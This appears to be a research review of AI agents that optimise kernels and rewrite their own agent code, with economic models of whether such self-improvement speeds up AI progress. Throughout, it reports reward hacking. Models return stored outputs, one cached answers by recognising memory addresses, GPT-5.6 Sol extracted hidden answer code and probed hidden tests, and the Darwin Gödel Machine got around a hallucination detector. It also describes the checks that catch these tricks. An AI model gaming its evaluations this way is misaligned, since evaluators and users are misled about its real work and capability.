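Better models have not solved the problem. Hari and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 the same 59 KernelBench tasks, with 40 attempts at each, and then filtered out kernels that skipped the intended calculation. In one agent design, GPT-5.2's kernels were on average 2.85 times as fast as PyTorch after this filtering, compared with 5.34 times before it.

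The same design with GPT-5-mini would have gone from 1.27 to 2.28, mostly because the smaller model often called PyTorch's own library functions instead of writing a kernel. Those calls give correct answers but don't show that the model can write kernels. By contrast, much of GPT-5.2's false gain came from kernels that skipped the required computation. In each agent design, between 104 and 139 of its 2,360 attempts returned a fixed or stored output, which the weaker models rarely did. Hari and colleagues suspect that building a stored result that passes the test takes more skill.

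Once a kernel with a false speedup had scored well, later attempts in the same search usually kept its shortcut. The agent took such shortcuts much less often when it had to follow fixed phases, estimating the possible gain and comparing ideas before writing any code.

In Luo and colleagues' contest entry, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 returned stored answers. The test program repeated each measurement with inputs at the same memory addresses, and one kernel detected those addresses and returned its first answer again. It appeared to be more than 1,000 times as fast as PyTorch's kernel.

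False speedups also occur outside kernel optimization. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports a growing number of exploits on GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up existing software. The agents cheated on difficult but realistic tasks, whereas other researchers had provoked cheating with contradictory tasks that no honest solution could pass.

METR had a similar problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long a task the model can handle. The test measures capability, not speed, but it also relies on programs that check the model's work. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

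The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But this may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts in which it cheated removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It also thinks the wording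 of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so another test might have found a different rate.

### What the usual checks catch

The simplest check for a false speedup is to compare a kernel's time with the minimum the hardware allows. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each takes about 137 billion operations. At the H100's peak of about 990 trillion operations per second, that takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. A kernel that appears faster has either skipped some of the work or been timed incorrectly.

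This check rarely gives false alarms, but it misses many false kernels. If a genuine kernel takes 0.20 milliseconds, a false one that takes 0.15 stays within the limit and looks 1.33 times as fast. When Hari and colleagues applied such a limit, it caught few of the false kernels because most were not fast enough to exceed it.

Hidden inputs are better at catching kernels that fit the test too closely. Lange and colleagues built a benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests each kernel with several sets of inputs and starting values. On its tasks, the best forward-pass kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, and the gains for the backward pass were smaller. They then timed some kernels on input sizes that the search had not used. Two kernels for simple operations lost speed, while one for a block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. The two that lost speed still gave correct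 answers, so a hidden test of correctness alone would not have revealed the slowdown.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies the same idea to thousands of agent runs by comparing the score an agent can see with its results on hidden tasks. Hidden tests help only if the submitted code can't access them, but Sol's intermediate submissions to METR did access them.

Independent timing exposed Sakana's error. It also catches speed differences that involve no cheating, such as those caused by chips running at a higher clock rate. The team repeating the measurements needs its own test program, because running the original flawed one on another machine would repeat the mistake.

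Many teams also prevent agents from editing the evaluator. Luo and colleagues allowed changes only to the kernel, so no agent could alter the tests or the trusted version. This blocks the crudest tricks, but a kernel can still recognise a repeated memory address, since that requires no change to the evaluator. A test that supplies new data at a new address each time would prevent this.

Luo and colleagues instead banned such caches in every agent's instructions. Instructions alone are unreliable. Hari and colleagues told GPT-5-mini not to game the test or rely on PyTorch's library. In one agent design, attempts that relied only on the library fell from 345 to 51, but attempts that gamed the test rose from 50 to 95. Gaming fell in two of the other three designs.

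Language models can also review the code, but they make mistakes. Lange and colleagues tuned three reviewers to find different types of error, and the reviewers judged 73% to 82% of kernels correctly. That's accurate enough to save testing time, and they helped raise the share of working forward-pass kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. But a reviewer that misjudges one kernel in five would let many false speedups through if it were the only safeguard. KernelBench's developers still advise inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand, because new exploits appear whenever they fix the known ones.

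### Sol-H3 and its fixed contract

All these checks depend on the kernel's task being clear. In a larger system, an agent can also gain speed by quietly changing the task. In *Sol-H3*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia used agents to speed up MiniMax-H3, an open model with 33 billion parameters that generates video with sound. They tried to prevent such changes by fixing in advance what the system must compute.

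The model starts from random noise and turns it into a video in many steps. Under the contract, the agents may change how kernels divide the work, how data is arranged in memory, how chips communicate and which number formats they use. They may not reduce the number of steps or change the generation procedure in any other way. The system accepts a change only if it is faster than the same baseline on the same hardware and passes a check of the numerical results.

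In the reported tests, Sol-H3 generates a five-second video in 1.434 seconds on eight of Nvidia's GB200 chips. On one GB200, it takes 6.23 seconds, which is 22.2 times as fast as the baseline serving software. On a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, it takes 56.2 seconds. This is a speedup of more than 30 times, partly because the whole system now fits in the machine's fast memory.

But the speedups of 22.2 and 30 include a change that the contract forbids the agents to make. The researchers themselves replaced the original 49 full-resolution steps with four steps at half the width and height, followed by three full-resolution steps run by a different model, LTX-2.5. If the time a step takes is proportional to the number of pixels, each small step takes a quarter as long as a full one, so the new schedule takes as long as four full steps. That alone would make generation about 12 times as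 fast, leaving a factor of about 1.8 of the 22.2 speedup for everything else. This estimate is rough because it ignores differences between the two models and assumes that the baseline ran all 49 steps.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a changed schedule produces a different video and that the resulting gain should not be confused with a faster way of doing the same job. A shorter schedule may still be worth having, but judging it requires comparing quality as well as speed.

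Gains within the contract are smaller and easier to interpret. In one profile of the full-resolution model, rearranging data and sending it between chips took 94 milliseconds per step, and attention took 341. A first attempt to combine the transfers reduced throughput by 4.7% because it copied the data twice. Better kernels avoided the extra copies and gave the same output, bit for bit. Even eliminating the 94 milliseconds would make these two parts of the step, taken together, only 1.28 times as fast.

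The contract leaves open the difficult question of how much rounding error to accept. It allows new number formats, so some accepted changes alter the results slightly. Li and colleagues test these changes separately from the exact ones. They call their search "recursive self-improvement", but the video model it speeds up plays no part in writing the kernels.

### What to ask of a claimed speedup

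Checking a claimed speedup starts with identifying what became faster and what it was compared with. The next question is whether the old and new versions did the same work, with the same inputs, precision and number of steps, on the same hardware.

A result also deserves more trust if someone outside the team has timed it with a separate program, on inputs the search never used. The number of rejected attempts is useful too, but companies rarely publish it. A team that reports no false speedups after thousands of attempts may not have looked for them.

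Real use provides a final check on a claimed gain, because a kernel that skips required work will eventually give users wrong answers. The gain from Google's scheduling rule held up in real use.

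## Agents that rewrite their own agent code

The companies' reports do not show whether an improved system is better at making the next improvement. The most direct tests come from experiments on agent code, which consists of the prompts, tools and memory around a model and the control flow that determines what the model does next. In these experiments, a language model rewrites the code while its weights stay the same. Because a new version needs no training run, researchers can try dozens of versions and repeat the whole process. MiniMax ran a 100-round experiment of this type with M2.7, but researchers outside the companies have published far more detail about theirs.

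### From STOP to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so later systems test each change instead.

An early example is STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer, 2024). It starts with a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then runs that program on its own code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes a full programming agent that revises itself in the same way. One revision can take about an hour.

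The Darwin Gödel Machine adds an archive of agent versions. In each round, the system picks a stored version, which reads its own code and the records of its failures and then rewrites itself. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and stores it if it runs, even if it scores worse than others. A weak version can have descendants that outscore the rest, as the slow attention kernel did in Qu and colleagues' search. According to Huxiu, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another programming benchmark. The agent's changes to itself included more precise editing tools and a step that generates several solutions and compares them.

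Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at rewriting itself. When the agent doing the rewriting (the improver) stayed fixed, the SWE-bench score reached 39%, compared with 50% when it could change, so letting it change accounts for 11 of the 30 points gained. That supports the idea, but the two searches soon had different agents to work on, so the comparison doesn't show that a later improver would beat an earlier one on the same agent.

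The Darwin Gödel Machine also cheated. In an experiment on reducing hallucinations, it sometimes got around the program that detected them.

### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting

Weco, a start-up, announced AIDE² in July 2026. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe how it works.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code and a fixed budget in dollars, and tries to raise the code's score. The tasks include training models, solving algorithm puzzles and improving other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The research agent sees a public score as it works, but AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the agent's results on private data beat the best so far. About a quarter of the working rewrites that failed this test had beaten the current best on the public score, so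 the private data blocked many false improvements.

The agent in the outer loop was Weco's commercial product, which people had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The product stayed in the outer loop for all eight days of the run, editing the code of the improved agents, which never wrote the next improvement themselves.

The product proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² kept seven. The score on private data rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the product itself. AIDE² kept two and four rewrites in two further runs.

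Luck alone can produce a series of accepted changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that if 99 proposals are no better than the original and differ only by random measurement error, a loop that keeps every new record will still accept 4.2 of them on average. Such lucky records mostly come early. By the same formula, only about 1.5 would come after step 20, whereas Weco's run had five. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole series, but results on tasks that played no part in the selection are better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested four agents on such tasks:

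| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Weco's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent, from step 85, clearly beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. Its lead over Weco's product is less certain. The two are nearly tied on FML-Bench, and the weather result comes from three runs of a single task. The lead on ALE-Bench is large, but even the deliberately stripped-down starting agent did as well as the product there. Most of the gain on new tasks came by step 47, since only ALE-Bench improved clearly after that.

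Many of the changes would be familiar to an engineer. The starting agent always built on its best solution and put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent switches between five strategies and reads a short summary of its history. On two of the benchmarks, the summary made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run. The final agent also has a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the test runs, they found the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose.

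Another change fixed a scoring program that marked every test case as failed if a single one crashed. The fix may have raised the agent's score without making it a better researcher, which is another reason to rely on the outside benchmarks.

To measure cheating, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write kernels and then put them into the training code of three small models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of its speedup in real training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The rate for Weco's product was 39%. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent's advantage over the product is about three cases. The definition also covers kernels that weren't written to cheat but work badly in a real program. AIDE² had not selected for less cheating, and Srikanth and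 colleagues don't know which changes caused the fall.

### The same budget for both improvers

None of these results shows whether the new agent is better at improving agents than the old one. The agent being improved also changes during a search, and may become easier or harder to improve. Suppose any improver would add 2 points to agent A and 10 points to agent B. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks five times as good, although the two are equal. A fair test therefore has to start both improvers from the same agent, with the same budget.

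Srikanth and colleagues ran what they called the ignition test, which compared an agent rewriting its own code with Weco's product doing the rewriting. Both sides started with the agent from step 47 and had three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the product.

The self-improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the product. Weco had earlier treated this as a real gain in speed, according to Huxiu, but the paper calls the whole comparison inconclusive because three runs per side are too few. Even a clear result would only have compared the agent with a strong product. A run with the stripped-down starting agent in the outer loop would have tested more directly whether 47 steps of rewriting had produced a better improver.

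Few other researchers have compared earlier and later improvers under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies that use the term "recursive self-improvement". Of these, 26 apply the term to their own system and claim a better improver. Twenty-three of the 26 compare that improver with something, but only four give an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget. The later improver did better in three of the four, and the fourth, STOP, had mixed results.

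*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the three positive results. The original improver worked on one copy of a system, and an updated improver worked on another. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, nearly 50% more. Recursive self-improvement requires this kind of gain. However, the system also creates training data and changes the model's weights, so the result doesn't show what changing the agent code alone can achieve. STOP and AIDE², which both leave the weights unchanged, found no clear gain.

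*RSIFlow* (2026) also tried successive improvers on the same starting agent and reports that the later ones did better. Other studies, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, compare a changing improver with a fixed one over a whole run. In *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), an agent with a changing improver scored 1.326 on new tasks, and one with a fixed improver scored 1.207. Agents seldom changed the improver unprompted, but when the researchers explicitly allowed it, such changes made up 20% to 45% of those the agents kept.

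Chen and colleagues found 23 published comparisons, of which 22 favour the new system, but researchers may be less likely to publish a loop that failed. Only 22% of the studies that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement ran the full loop at least twice and checked the results independently, so many of the successes could be due to chance.

### What checking costs

Srikanth and colleagues write that a conclusive ignition test would be prohibitively expensive. Testing a change to an agent costs much more than proposing one, because the new agent has to run on many tasks, often several times. In *MetaShare* (2026), tripling the number of agents that proposed changes kept the total cost in the same range, because testing accounted for most of it.

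In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted all the tokens used to improve an agent, including those for changes it later rejects. They call this total the "RSI tax". They gave six methods the same series of 194 programming and command-line tasks, with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. They recorded an agent's result on each task before letting it learn from that task.

Three of the methods test each proposed change on earlier tasks. These tests used 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of the tokens that the methods used for self-improvement. Self-improvement used more tokens than doing the tasks, and the published totals imply that the tests used roughly 48% to 61% of all tokens.

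A much simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of the other three in every setting and used about two-thirds fewer tokens. After every four tasks, the model revised a single note of at most 2,048 tokens about its recent failures, without testing whether the new note helped. An agent using this method was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than one that never learned, and used 3.6% more tokens.

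Some of the differences are tiny. DeepSeek solved 78.7% of the command-line tasks with the note and 77.5% with Meta-Harness, one of the expensive methods, a difference of one task in 89. Zhang and colleagues also adapted the methods to a stream of tasks. One method, EvoSkill, which normally checks its agents on a fixed set, had to retest old versions as the set changed. With DeepSeek, the retesting alone used 497 million tokens, compared with 182 million for the command-line tasks themselves.

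The series was also short, which puts methods that use many tokens up front at a disadvantage. Meta-Harness's agents used 30 million fewer tokens on those 89 tasks than the agent with the note, but the search for those agents used 578 million. If the search stopped there and the saving per task stayed the same, it would take about 1,700 tasks to save as many tokens as the search used. That is far more tasks than one small project would run, but a company whose agent handles millions of requests would easily reach that number.

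Developers can also test rewrites less often. ELITE, a method from November 2026, combines useful parts of several rewrites without scoring each one on tasks. Huxiu reports that ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took nearly nine times as long. ELITE still checks that the new code runs, and showing that the method had worked still required an ordinary benchmark.

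### How far better agent code can go

If the weights stay the same, the same model proposes every improvement. Better agent code can help the model use its abilities, for example by keeping its prompts short or making it check its work. But these improvements run out, and a model that can't recognise a good research idea may not gain that ability from a better search program. Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, observe that self-improving systems tend to improve for a while and then level off. They think the level depends on how good the system is and how well it measures improvement.

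A long search may fit its test tasks too closely, as MiniMax's may have done, so the measurement can limit progress even when the model could still do better. RRSI, another of the expensive methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, is designed to prevent this by limiting the size of each change and rejecting changes that look specific to a benchmark. According to Huxiu, its developers report that it scored up to 4.3 points higher on unfamiliar benchmarks than a search without these limits. It still did worse than the simple note in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

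Some evidence also suggests that agent code can matter as much as the model. With a budget of $20 per attempt, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench using AIDE²'s final agent, while Claude Fable 5, a far more expensive model, scored 1,796 using the starting agent. Part of the gap may reflect price, since $20 buys less use of Fable 5. The starting agent also had a serious fault. Its prompts could outgrow the model's limit, which ended 48 of its runs early in this experiment.

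The new code also helped Fable 5 on ALE-Bench, so the gains were not specific to a weak model. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 did about equally well with either agent. That may be because a stronger model already does some of what the code was meant to help with, though a single benchmark can't establish this.

Changing the model's weights as well as the agent code could raise the limit on how much a system can improve. Tan and colleagues cite SIA, a system that did better when it updated both than when it changed only the agent code. But each attempt takes much more computation. SEAL, a method from MIT in which a model writes its own training material, has to train and test the model again for every proposal, as Huxiu explains. It can also damage abilities the model already had, so each check has to cover old skills as well as new ones.

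## What the efficiency gains imply for the pace of AI progress

The headline numbers in the documented cases measure such different things that they can't be compared directly. For each case, the table lists what changed, how much faster that part and the whole system became, and the baseline.

| Case | What changed | Component speedup | End-to-end gain | Baseline | Who measured it | Does the model that made the change benefit? |
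|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AlphaEvolve | Matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | 1.23 | 1% less training time | Rule written by experts | Google | Later Gemini models do |
| Google, AlphaEvolve | Job scheduling in data centres | None given | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Rule in production | Google | Only indirectly |
| Meta, KernelEvolve | Kernels for the ads model Andromeda | None given | Over 60% more serving throughput | PyTorch's compiler and chip makers' libraries | Meta | No |
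| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Service for GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.71 for one kernel | 3.2 times the throughput | First working version | Z.ai | No, a related model does |
| MiniMax, M2.7 | Agent code | Not applicable | 30% better results on internal tests | Undisclosed | MiniMax | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Codex | Division of GPT-5.5 requests on a chip | None given | Token generation over 20% faster | Fixed split in production | OpenAI | Unclear |
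| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Kernels for serving Sol | None given | 20% lower serving costs | Not specified | OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Training code for a small model, as a test | 52 for the test program | None reported | Code with much room for improvement | Anthropic | No |
| RSIBench-Infra, GPT-6 Astra | 20 serving and training tasks | Not applicable | 1.33 times the speed (median) | Official instructions for each model | ByteDance and Tsinghua University | No |

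In all these cases, people chose the problem and a program could test the answer. The companies measured their own gains, and only Anthropic published a human's result on the same task. The cases differ most in their baselines, which range from Google's expert-tuned rule to Z.ai's first working version. Only Google's kernel has a published effect on the training of a leading language model.

### Days of progress

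One way to compare these gains is to ask how long the field would normally take to make the same saving. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of capability. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a change that makes training s times as fast is worth

days of progress = 365 × ln(s) / ln(g)

For Google's 1% saving, s is 1/0.99. The saving equals 3.3 days of progress if efficiency triples every year, or two days if it grows sixfold every year.

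*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several estimates of g. For pre-training, the initial training on text, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 at the frontier. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.5 in 2025, while Ho estimated 10 in 2026. Estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain, partly because companies no longer publish how much computation their models use.

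| Yearly growth in efficiency | Value of 1% less training time | Value of 20% less training time | Value of raising MFU from 40% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pre-training, small models) | 9 days | 6.6 months | 27 months |
| 2.5 times (pre-training, frontier models) | 4 days | 2.9 months | 12 months |
| 3 times (pre-training, 2024 estimate) | 3.3 days | 2.4 months | 10 months |
| 3.5 times (whole process, 2025 estimate) | 2.9 days | 2.1 months | 8.8 months |
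| 6 times (for comparison) | 2 days | 1.5 months | 6.1 months |
| 10 times (whole process, 2026 estimate) | 1.6 days | 1.2 months | 4.8 months |

By these estimates, Google's kernel is worth between 1.5 and 9 days of progress. The equivalence is only in value, because most estimates of algorithmic efficiency count the operations a model needs, while a faster kernel performs the same operations in less time. Its effect is closer to that of owning 1% more chips. The computation companies use for training has also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Computation and efficiency together grow about 13-fold a year, and at that rate a 1% saving is worth about a day and a half of progress.

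Efficiency gains can also be converted into points on a capability index. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's data to estimate that ten times as much training computation adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a 1% saving in training computation adds less than a tenth of a point, compared with the one point by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscored Claude Opus 4.7.

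Serving gains affect research less directly, because the effect depends on how the company uses the freed chips. Suppose a company uses half its chips for serving and half for research, and it cuts the computation needed for serving by 20%, which frees a tenth of all its chips. If they all go to research, research has 20% more computation, which is about two months of growth if computation triples every year. If the company uses them to answer more users' requests instead, research gains only what the extra revenue pays for.

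### The ceiling on chip use

MFU cannot exceed 100%, so a training run that starts at 40% can become at most 2.5 times as fast through better use of its chips. At a growth rate of 3 times a year, this would be a one-time gain equal to about ten months of progress. In practice, chips fall short of their advertised peak, so the realistic limit is closer to 2 times.

Other kinds of improvement have produced much larger gains. Algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Better use of the chips alone could hardly have produced a gain that large.

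METR estimated that each 1% speedup in the speedrun took roughly 16 hours of human effort, or $2,500, and that most of that time went into ideas that failed. The estimate is very uncertain, as it is based on interviews with two of the most active contributors and a language model's assessment of each step. But a 1% saving on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars is worth far more than $2,500, so companies have good reason to let agents look for even small savings.

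Utilisation falls with each new chip or model design until someone retunes the kernels, so agents that tune kernels quickly can still provide a recurring benefit, though mostly by keeping utilisation from dropping.

### From cheaper computation to better models

Efficiency gains can improve a future model in several ways. The simplest is a longer or larger training run for the same money, and another is more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going into experiments and unreleased models. By that estimate, a kernel that speeds up only the final run affects about a tenth of research computation, while one that researchers also use in their experiments affects nearly all of it.

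Cheaper serving also makes research agents cheaper, but this accounts for little of the growth in how much work they do. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on agents was near zero in February 2026 and roughly quadrupled between June and late August, far more than a 20% saving could explain. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

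Agents also free engineers' time, but making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on chips. Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research estimates a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity, which Todd expects to make progress about 1.2 times as fast. On these figures, progress grows with researchers' productivity raised to the power of about 0.39. With the same exponent, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's view that such a gain would less than double the pace.

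Efficiency can also raise revenue, which pays for chips and data. Meta's faster ads models could help its AI research in this way. Cunningham and colleagues consider such effects within single firms "self-evidently already occurring". These effects are slower than that of a better research agent because data centres take time to build.

### A single gain and a faster rate

A one-time efficiency gain makes later models arrive earlier but doesn't speed up progress after that. If Google trains every future Gemini model with the better kernel, each one arrives a few days earlier, and the gap between successive models stays the same.

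Progress speeds up if agents keep finding new savings that engineers would have missed. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year without agents, and agents cut training time by another 20% every year. Efficiency then grows 3.75-fold a year, which makes progress about 20% faster. If all the agents' savings came from better use of the chips, this speedup would last only about four years, because model FLOPs utilization (MFU) that started at 40% would by then have reached 100%.

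Efficiency gains can make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate. Acceleration requires each round of savings to produce a larger one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Suppose a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.3% in the next development cycle, 0.09% in the one after, and so on. The effect fades, and the total comes to about 1.4%. If each improvement instead led to a slightly larger one, the effects would keep growing.

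The current speed of AI progress is therefore a poor guide to whether improvements in AI are speeding up further improvements. A company can progress rapidly just because it has excellent researchers and plenty of chips. The reproduction number can also exceed 1 for some time before the acceleration shows in benchmark results.

### The standard feedback model

Economists usually study this question with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how recent work applies it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour. Then

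increase in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because two teams working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as efficiency rises.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, the growth rate falls over time. AI changes this if it can do the research itself. The amount of AI labour is the computation available to run AI researchers, C, multiplied by how efficiently they use it: L = C × A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

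growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If the exponent λ exceeds the exponent β, the research labour added by each rise in efficiency more than offsets the growing difficulty, and growth accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. Growth slows if β is larger.

Suppose that AI does all the research and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23, so the second doubling takes 9.7 months and the fifth takes 5.2. If the two values are swapped, each doubling lowers the growth rate by the same factor, and progress slows even though AI does all the research. The second doubling then takes 14.8 months and the fifth takes 27.6.

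In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only about 64 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this is harder to reach than it is in such equations, because they leave out generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If building and testing a new system always takes at least some fixed period, growth can be extremely fast but can't become infinite at a particular date. In the example, the twentieth doubling would have to take about a week, while Beam's main training run alone took three weeks.

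Faster training software also speeds up the loop by shortening the time between model generations, an effect the basic equation leaves out. A 1% shorter training run makes little difference to that time too, particularly if people still spend weeks preparing data and checking the finished model.

### When chips for experiments are limited

The basic equation counts only labour, but ideas about AI need testing, and tests need chips. Suppose research effort depends equally on AI labour and on the computation available for experiments, E:

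research effort = L^0.5 × E^0.5

If E is fixed, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 41%. The exponent λ applies to half the old effect, so growth accelerates only if 0.5 × λ exceeds β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the left side is 0.4, and growth that would have accelerated now slows down. The three cases compare as follows:

| Doubling of efficiency | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5, fixed experiments |
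|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9.7 months | 14.8 months | 12.9 months |
| Third | 7.9 months | 18.2 months | 13.8 months |
| Fourth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth | 5.2 months | 27.6 months | 15.8 months |

The limit would be even tighter if labour could not replace experiments at all. Having ten times as many ideas would help the company little if it could test only as many as before. Qu and colleagues' kernel search had this problem on a small scale when agents had to queue for GPUs.

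Efficiency gains can also loosen the limit, since a faster kernel or a better training method lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If the number of experiments grew in proportion to A, the exponent would return to 0.8 and growth would accelerate again. The limit could instead tighten if researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the newest ones, because those models keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as an open question. Two of them, Whitfill and Wu, had earlier used companies' responses to changing prices to estimate how well labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

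The amount of training computation also limits efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency has improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some algorithms help only at large scale. If a company stopped adding chips, further algorithms of this type would eventually stop helping. This limit applies less to faster kernels, which have much the same effect as extra chips.

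Chips appeared to be scarcer in early 2026. Todd reports that the price of renting them, which had normally fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. Better research agents could have raised demand, but Todd also offers the popularity of Anthropic's products as an explanation.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI progress has crossed the threshold. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

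return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained per unit of efficiency

The return to research is estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have grown close to threefold a year, so the return is about 1. The last quantity, 6.5, comes from the relationship between Epoch's index and training computation. The product therefore exceeds 1 if one additional index point raises research effort by at least 15%.

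They estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave researchers no clear benefit and take the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey at face value, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

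If research effort rises by 10%, efficiency also ends up 10% higher, which adds about 0.6 index points. Each index point raises research effort by 9%, so the better models raise it by a further 5.6%. The next round adds about 3%, and later rounds add less each time, bringing the total increase in research effort to roughly 23%. A loop below the threshold can thus more than double the effect of an improvement without causing runaway growth.

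The 9% is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity because it also depends on chips. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would have averaged about 19% a point, above the threshold.

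Naam (2026), a technology writer who is generally optimistic about AI, is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He claims that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, whose own figure of 9% falls short by a factor of only 1.8. The two results differ largely because of different estimates of how much AI already helps. In the model, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times corresponds to research effort rising by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points, instead of a factor of 4.

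A gain in that range is believable, since METR's estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.67 times as fast, close to the upper end. Treated as a gain in research effort and spread over 16 index points, this comes to 3.3% per point. The loop would have to be nearly five times as strong to reach the threshold. Anthropic could therefore be progressing twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and still be well below the threshold. A 1.67-fold gain would put the loop over the threshold only if nearly all of it had come with the last three index points.

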